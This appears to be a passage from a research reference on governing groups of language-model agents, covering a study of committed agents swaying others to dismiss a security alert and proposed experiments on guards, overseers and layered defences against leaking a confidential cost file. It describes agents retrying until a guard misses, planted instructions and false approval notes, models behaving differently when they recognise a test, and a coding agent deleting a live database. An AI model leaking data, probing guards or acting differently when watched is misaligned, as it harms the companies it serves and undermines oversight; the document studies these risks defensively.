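*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) provides the best evidence that small tests can predict larger ones. It measured how a few agents that always made the same choice shifted the decisions of the rest, and it forecast that shift from how the group behaved before they joined.

In the main experiment, 12 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judge a security alert about data leaving a company. Each agent either escalates the alert to a person or dismisses it. Agents meet in random pairs and earn points for making the same choice, but neither sees the other's choice until both have decided. Each remembers its last five encounters. After 15 rounds without interference, the researchers replace some agents with committed agents, which always dismiss the alert.

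The forecast has three steps:

1. From 12 harmless runs, measure *g*(*d*), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when *d* of its last five partners did.
2. Calculate how often an agent will meet a partner that dismisses the alert once the committed agents arrive. If *k* of the *N* agents are committed and the rest dismiss with probability *m*, this is roughly *φ* = [(*N* − *k*)*m* + *k*] / *N*.
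3. Use *φ* to work out how likely each value of *d* is, and average *g*(*d*) over those values. The forecast is the value of *m* for which this average equals *m* itself.

For example, if 4 of 12 agents are committed to dismissing the alert and the other 8 dismiss it half the time, an agent's partner will dismiss it about 67% of the time. This makes the 8 more likely to dismiss it, which raises the 67% further. The third step finds the point at which both rates stop rising.

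Magistrali and Shani recorded their forecasts before running the attacks. They forecast that the other agents would dismiss the alert 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0% of the time when there were two, four and five committed agents. The measured rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. Their standard for success was an error of at most five points, which was too generous because guessing 65% every time would also have met it. But their forecasts were off by an average of 0.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the constant guess.

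They then applied the same harmless data to larger groups, with a small correction because agents can't meet themselves.

| Agents in the group | Committed agents | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 (one third) | 66.3% | 63.3% |
| 24 | 8 (one third) | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| 48 | 16 (one third) | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| 12 | 6 (half) | 71.7% | 68.8% |
| 24 | 12 (half) | 71.0% | 68.1% |
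| 48 | 24 (half) | 70.7% | 67.4% |

All six forecasts were about three points too high. The error was just as large with 12 agents, so group size did not cause it. Size hardly affected the outcome when the share of committed agents stayed the same, probably because each agent met one partner at a time and remembered five encounters however large the group was. Assuming that 48 agents would behave like 12 would have produced an error of at most 1.4 points, less than the forecast error.

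A small change to the task reduced the forecasts' accuracy much more than quadrupling the size of the group did. In the alert used above, a minor log record had arrived late. In a second version, the record was still missing. The researchers measured *g*(*d*) again for this version and forecast dismissal rates of 42.7% near the end of a short attack and 47.8% near the end of a longer one. The measured rates were 58.2% and 59.6%. Agents rarely dismissed this alert in the harmless runs, so the data included only 11 decisions by an agent whose last five partners had all dismissed it. Forecasts based on harmless runs are unreliable for attacks that put agents in situations that rarely arise in those runs.

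The method also omits the agents' arguments. When agents could read one another's reasons, dismissal rates in a set of 20-round attacks were lower than forecast and rose little as the number of committed agents increased. Agents in the joint bid would certainly exchange reasons. We also don't know whether the method works for other models. Magistrali and Shani tried models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, but they gave nearly the same answer to a given alert every time, which left too little variation to measure a response.

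An equation can also predict the average accurately but miss the event that matters. The researchers counted a group as captured if at least three quarters of its honest agents were dismissing the alert at the end of three rounds in a row. One of eight 12-agent groups with no committed agents was captured. For the cost file, the chance of a single leak matters more than the agents' average caution, and the equation doesn't forecast that chance.

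### Real use

The classification by Reid and colleagues of who governs a group of agents helps to show where the experiments apply.

| Who governs the agents | Closest experiments | What the experiments leave out |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Chen's rules about losses; the historical institutions | The organisation's own tools, data and staff |
| Several organisations under shared rules | Fines in the Cournot market; the confidential file in POLIS | Separate records, private instructions and people who dispute decisions |
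| No common authority | Agents that found and leave their own centres | False identities, unknown agents and ways around the rules |

The experiments apply best to a single organisation because it can copy its own system, test it, and control what changes afterwards. They are harder to apply to the joint bid. In the Cournot market, one program had access to every firm's output, but the pump maker and the casing firm keep separate records, and neither can inspect the other's agent. The two companies would have to agree to share records before they could enforce a similar rule.

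No experiment in the table represents an open environment. In the simulation with self-formed centres, software determined when agents could leave and how much a centre could take from them. On the open internet, an agent might return under another name or ignore the rules.

Real systems also have fewer connected agents than many of the designs assume. Reid and colleagues consulted people in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that, as of mid-2026, companies rarely built systems of agents that worked together. Coding tools were an exception and already divided work among several agents. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still represent the suppliers.

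The papers proposing and testing these governance designs report no measured outcomes from real use. Data on failures are generally scarce, partly because companies worry about their reputations. According to Reid and colleagues, the public mostly hears about dramatic cases, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's live database. Counting such cases can't show whether a rule reduces leaks, because the count leaves out minor failures and the times the rule worked.

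Reid and colleagues describe "a wide validity gap" between tests and deployment. In real use, the agents and the connections between them may change, and agents adapt to one another.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a market with two products, round numbers and an instruction to maximise profit is easy to recognise as one. An agent might obey a rule there because it expects someone to check, or break it because no real customer would be harmed. A simulation could therefore make a rule look better or worse than it would be in use.

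Companies are unlikely to fill this gap quickly. Their risk assessors often refuse to approve agents whose possible actions they can't list in advance, so many systems never get past the experimental stage. Reid and colleagues suggest a company could instead treat an agent somewhat like an apprentice and gather evidence about it as it works. In the joint bid, the companies could start with figures that would do little harm if leaked. They could then count the leaks and the wrongly blocked files before trusting the agents with the full cost file.

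## Small experiments that would tell the designs apart

Companies may need years to collect figures on leaks from real work, but a small team could use simulations to test many of the claims on which the designs differ. The four experiments below are proposals made for this reference, and nobody appears to have run any of them in full. Each uses the joint bid or the Cournot market and needs at most 48 agents.

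### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that a leak occurs in a share *p*₁ of runs without a rule and *p*₂ of runs with it, and that *p̄* is the average of the two. The number of runs needed in each condition is roughly:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real fall of this size, at 80%.

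| Fall in the share of runs with a leak | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 58 |
| 40% to 20% | 82 |
| 12% to 6% | 356 |

Each row halves the harm, but rare harms take far more runs to study. In the POLIS delegation task, agents without a rule committed violations in 12% of episodes overall and in 40.3% of a set of difficult cases. A team with little money should therefore start with difficult cases, although its result will apply only to those cases.

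The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Thirty agents trading in one market count as one run, because each affects the others.

A result of zero violations needs a different calculation. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

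For the 384 clean episodes in POLIS, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 0.8%. Abdullah X gives 0.99%, the top of a two-sided interval. But the 384 episodes came from only 96 scenarios, each played by four models. If *m* runs share a scenario and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, the effective number of runs is *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce 384 runs to about 202 and raise the limit to 1.5%. If all four models always reacted to a scenario the same way, the limit would be 3.1%. To show that leaks happen less than once in a thousand runs, a team would need about 3,000 independent runs without a leak.

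### Experiment 1: showing a rule and enforcing it

This experiment separately varies whether agents see the rule and whether software enforces it, giving four conditions. The follow-up that Abdullah X plans for POLIS also varies information and enforcement separately. Running the experiment in both a market and a delegation task would help explain why written rules worked in one and failed in the other.

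In the delegation task, the casing firm's agent earns 10 points if it sends the cost file without permission. If it asks for approval, it earns 9, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the level of temptation, and no other permitted route earns more. The agent can therefore give up as many as eight points by obeying, compared with one in POLIS.

In the market, the rule requires each firm to make at least 20 units of both products. Unlike a general ban on collusion, it specifies exactly what is allowed. The experimenters vary the temptation by setting the cost of each firm's weaker product at $40, $42, $45 or $50 per unit, while the stronger one stays at $40. As the weaker product's cost rises, the extra profit from dividing the market grows from $200 to about $356 a round. A firm that competes gives up 11% to 20% of the profit it could earn by dividing the market, which is close to what an agent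 gives up when approval is worth 9 or 8 points. At every cost level, competing firms would make at least about 27 units of each product, so the rule would not constrain them.

The software refuses a prohibited action with the same neutral message in both tasks, whether or not the agent has seen the rule, and lets the agent choose again. It should randomly let through one prohibited attempt in five, because a perfect guard would prevent every violation however the agents behaved. An agent that tries three times then has a 49% chance of getting through (1 − 0.8³). Such persistence is a realistic worry, since 8 of the 32 episodes in which the POLIS guard that checked a file's current label blocked an action still ended in a violation.

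The main outcome is whether an agent's first choice breaks the rule, because a refusal may reveal a hidden rule and so affect later choices. The experimenters should also count completed violations and finished bids, and record the prices buyers pay, since firms could obey the rule and still harm buyers. For example, if each firm made 40 units of its stronger product and 20 of the other, the price would be $70, the same as in a divided market.

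| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A clear written rule is enough | Showing the rule at least halves prohibited first choices in both tasks, at every level of temptation | The benefit disappears as obeying becomes more expensive |
| Enforcement is necessary | The written rule fails at high temptation, while the guard reduces violations whether or not agents know the rule | Agents retry until the guard misses, or the written rule alone does as well as the guard |
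| The two work best together | Agents that know the rule make fewer attempts, so the guard misses fewer violations | The combination does no better than the more successful of the two alone |

With 82 runs for each combination of condition and temptation, each task takes 1,312 runs per model. If each market run has two agents and 50 rounds, the market task needs about 131,000 model calls. The POLIS study used 10,720 calls and cost about $3, so at the same price per call the market task would cost about $37. The actual cost could be several times higher because the market agents read longer histories. Testing whether the guard's benefit depends on showing the rule would take about twice as many runs per condition as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

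### Experiment 2: forms of authority at equal cost

In this experiment, four agents work on ten joint bids in a row and receive both proper and improper requests for the cost file. In every condition except the one without governance, three more agents read each request and write an opinion on it. Every condition has the same token budget, and the experiment counts both leaks and wrong refusals.

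| Condition | Role of the three additional agents |
|---|---|
| No governance | None; the four working agents have the whole token budget |
| Placebo | They give opinions that nobody has to follow |
| Single overseer | One decides, and the other two advise it |
| Tiers | All three must approve a release, one after another |
| Majority vote | Two of the three must approve |
| Self-organisation | They only give opinions, but the working agents can see who has leaked before and refuse to share files with them |

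The placebo adds the same agents, reading and advice as the overseer, but no authority. If the overseer prevents no more leaks than the placebo, its power to refuse didn't help, even if the group did better than one without governance. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) made a similar comparison for ordinary work, changing only whether a manager could send work back and keeping the roles, prompts, tools and models fixed. Teams whose manager had that authority used 51.5% more tokens and did no better on any quality measure.

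Equalising the budget is difficult. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts every token that any agent writes, including hidden reasoning and messages to other agents, and caps the total in each episode. This rule suits the experiment, but it omits the tokens that agents read. When one of seven agents sends a 1,000-token message to the others, the group writes 1,000 tokens and reads 6,000. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore counts both against the budget. Providers' token counts can also be unreliable, so *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) instead matches the budget requested from each system.

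The best approach is to choose one definition of equal resources for the main comparison and report a second as a check. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) did this when comparing a team with a single agent. The team did not beat the single agent when both made the same number of model calls, and it only tied when it had two to three times the computation.

The designs should differ in the errors they produce. Suppose each additional agent approves 20% of improper requests and refuses 10% of proper ones. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 requests, 50 of them improper, if the agents made mistakes independently.

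| Design | Improper releases | Proper requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Single overseer | 10 | 95 |
| Tiers | 0.4 | 257 |
| Majority vote | 5.2 | 27 |

If the three agents were copies that always made the same mistakes, all three designs would produce 10 improper releases and 95 wrong refusals. The case for tiers would be much weaker if they leaked as much as the single overseer, and the case for voting would be much weaker if the vote reduced neither kind of error. Self-organisation should improve with experience, so it would fail the test if leaks fell no more from the first five bids to the last five than they did under the placebo.

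The table also shows why experimenters must measure usefulness as well as harm. An overseer that refused everything would prevent every leak but also block all 950 proper requests. Tiers would prevent about five more leaks than a vote but wrongly hold back about 230 more files. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage a leak does, so the experimenters should decide beforehand how many wrong refusals they would accept to prevent one leak.

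Each run is a series of ten bids, and the main outcome is whether a leak occurs in the last five. Because five conditions are compared with the placebo, the limit on false positives should be 1% for each comparison instead of 5%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 25% in the share of runs with a leak then takes 87 runs per condition instead of 58, or 522 runs per model for all six conditions.

### Experiment 3: layers alone and together

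To find out whether layers of protection fail together, a team could write 300 attacks on the cost file, such as false approval notes, relabelled copies and requests for a paraphrase. It would run the same attacks against four layers:

- a written rule in the agent's instructions
- a filter that looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads
- a second model that reviews outgoing messages
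- a software check of the file's original permission

The team would test each layer alone, all four together, every set of three, and an agent with no protection. These ten conditions take 3,000 runs. Comparing the sets of three with all four together shows whether removing a layer makes any difference.

If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that get past all four should be the product of their separate miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula as *m*₁*m*₂*m*₃*m*₄. If each layer misses 30%, about 0.8% of attacks should get through, or two or three of the 300. Independent layers would let seven or more through only about 1% of the time, so that many would be good evidence that the layers tend to fail on the same attacks. Because the miss rates are estimates, the team should also shuffle each layer's recorded results among the attacks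 many times and count how often all four layers fail together on at least as many attacks as in the real test.

Layers can fail together without sharing a flaw. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee's result that independently built programs fail together simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard, and each of four layers independently misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall, and the product formula predicts that 0.01% will pass all four. The true figure is 1.25%, 125 times as high.

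People who haven't seen the results should therefore rate the difficulty of each attack, so the team can shuffle results only among attacks of similar difficulty. If the failures still coincide more often than chance would explain, a shared weakness is more likely. The team could then move the filter and the reviewer to a model from another company. This may not help much, since earlier research cited in the same paper found that models from different companies usually gave the same answer when both were wrong.

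A supporter of layered designs should predict a combined miss rate close to the product of the layers' individual miss rates, at least among attacks of similar difficulty. The design would fail the test if the four layers together stopped barely more attacks than the best one alone. The team should also send 300 harmless requests through the same layers, because wrong refusals accumulate. If each layer independently refused 5% of harmless requests, the four together would refuse about 19%.

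### Experiment 4: a stubborn minority in groups of 3, 12 and 48

In this experiment, agents discuss whether to release the cost file without the pump maker's approval and then vote. A third of them always argue and vote for release. The table shows the chance that a majority votes for release if each of the other agents independently has a 20% or 40% chance of doing so.

| Agents | Committed to release | Votes needed | Chance of release at 20% | Chance of release at 40% |
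|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 12 | 4 | 7 | 20% | 68% |
| 48 | 16 | 25 | 17% | 94% |

A larger group is safer if the minority persuades few of the others, and more dangerous if it persuades many. In the group of 48, the minority needs 9 of the other 32 votes, or 28%, and chance matters less than in a group of three. A supporter of voting should predict that releases become rarer as the group grows. If they become more common, adding voters is making the design worse.

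The team should run the same test with a single overseer that reads the arguments and decides. A good overseer would respond to the quality of the arguments and ignore how many agents repeat them. The hierarchical design would do badly if releases rose as the number of committed agents went from 1 to 4 to 16 while their share of the group stayed the same. In the voting groups, each agent should read messages from two others per round at every group size, so that agents in larger groups don't read more. The overseer has to read every message, because its test varies the number of arguments.

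Each attacked group needs a matching group that continues from the same saved discussion without a committed minority. Magistrali and Shani showed why when they compared agents that could read one another's explanations with agents that saw random words of the same length. With real explanations, the attackers changed the group's decisions less. But agents that read them were already more likely to dismiss the security alert without any attack, and the attackers captured their groups 39 rounds sooner on average. An experimenter who measured only the change caused by the attack would have wrongly concluded that real explanations made the groups safer.

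In a group of three with one committed agent, Magistrali and Shani's three-quarters threshold would make capture artificially hard, because both of the other agents would have to side with the committed one. The result of the vote is a fairer measure for comparing groups of different sizes. Counts of individual votes should leave out the committed agents, as *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) did with scripted agents that always contributed to a shared fund.

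### What to decide before the first run

Experimenters can get almost any result if they try enough versions. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's estimates, using 2,430 combinations of choices such as which model to use, how to word the prompt and how to handle outliers. Depending on the combination, the estimates appeared to move towards the number, away from it or not at all. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on one another.

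Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data, makes this harder. For the four experiments, the plan should fix:

- the exact version of each model, its settings and the full text of its instructions
- the token ceiling, the number of runs and the rule for stopping
- one main outcome, and how software or a judge will determine it
- the treatment of refusals, unreadable answers and retries
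- the result that would count against each design

The full text is necessary because a single sentence can decide the outcome. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a published game in which agents converge on a shared name. Their agents settled on the name they individually preferred in 7 of 20 runs when told to answer as outside observers, and in all 20 when told to answer as players. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) also found that one sentence about an agent's persona could erase or reverse a psychological effect.

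Published papers often omit such details. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations with language-model agents and found none that fully specified its main call to the model. Of the papers where it was relevant, 93% didn't report how often the software failed to read an answer. One person did all the scoring, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The review's proposed reporting standard is still a useful checklist for anyone writing a plan.

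Some choices need a pilot, and Vaccaro would allow them if the plan includes a rule for making them. For example, if leaks occur in fewer than 40% or more than 60% of pilot runs under the placebo, the team could change the reward for leaking by a set amount and try again. The plan should also include the number of prompts and models the team tried beforehand, because otherwise someone could test fifty versions in an afternoon and register only the best.

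Preregistration is worthwhile for experiments that support safety claims, because few operators will rerun a test before relying on its result. Some economists argue that preregistration is pointless when anyone can rerun an experiment for a dollar, but Vaccaro replies that low costs also make it easier to search for a favourable result, and that published code shows only the version the researchers kept.

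When a study registers its plan also matters. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) compared visible leaders, hidden coordinators and flat groups, and registered its plan a day after collecting the first part of its data. The plan still limited the choices in the analysis, but readers have to trust that nobody looked at that data before registering the plan.

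### Who should run the test

Someone other than the designer should run these experiments. Designers naturally spend more effort on their own system than on its rival, and they know which cases their system handles well. The governance graph's designers, for example, tuned their fines but compared them with only one wording of the ban.

A fair test would divide the work among three parties. Before any results exist, the designer sets every number in the design and confirms that the software implements it correctly, so they can't later blame a failure on a bond that was too small. A supporter of a rival design writes the strongest alternative, such as the best written rule. A third team writes the test cases, keeps them secret and runs both systems. If that is too expensive, the designer could at least ask a critic to write the cases.

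### What to publish without a test

An author who can't afford any experiment can still make one easy for somebody else. Besides the argument, the paper should contain:

1. **A specification that another team can build.** It states who may act, who reviews, every threshold and penalty, the text the agents read, and what happens when an agent gives an unreadable answer. For the cost file, it might require an agent to deposit a bond worth twice what it could gain from a leak, and specify who decides whether it loses the bond.
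2. **One prediction that could fail.** For example, the bond will reduce the share of bids with a leak from 40% to 20% or less, and at least 90% of proper requests will still go through. The author should also say which result would lead them to withdraw the claim.
3. **The cheapest test of that prediction.** Here it is 82 bids with the bond and 82 without, using the same agents and one inexpensive model.
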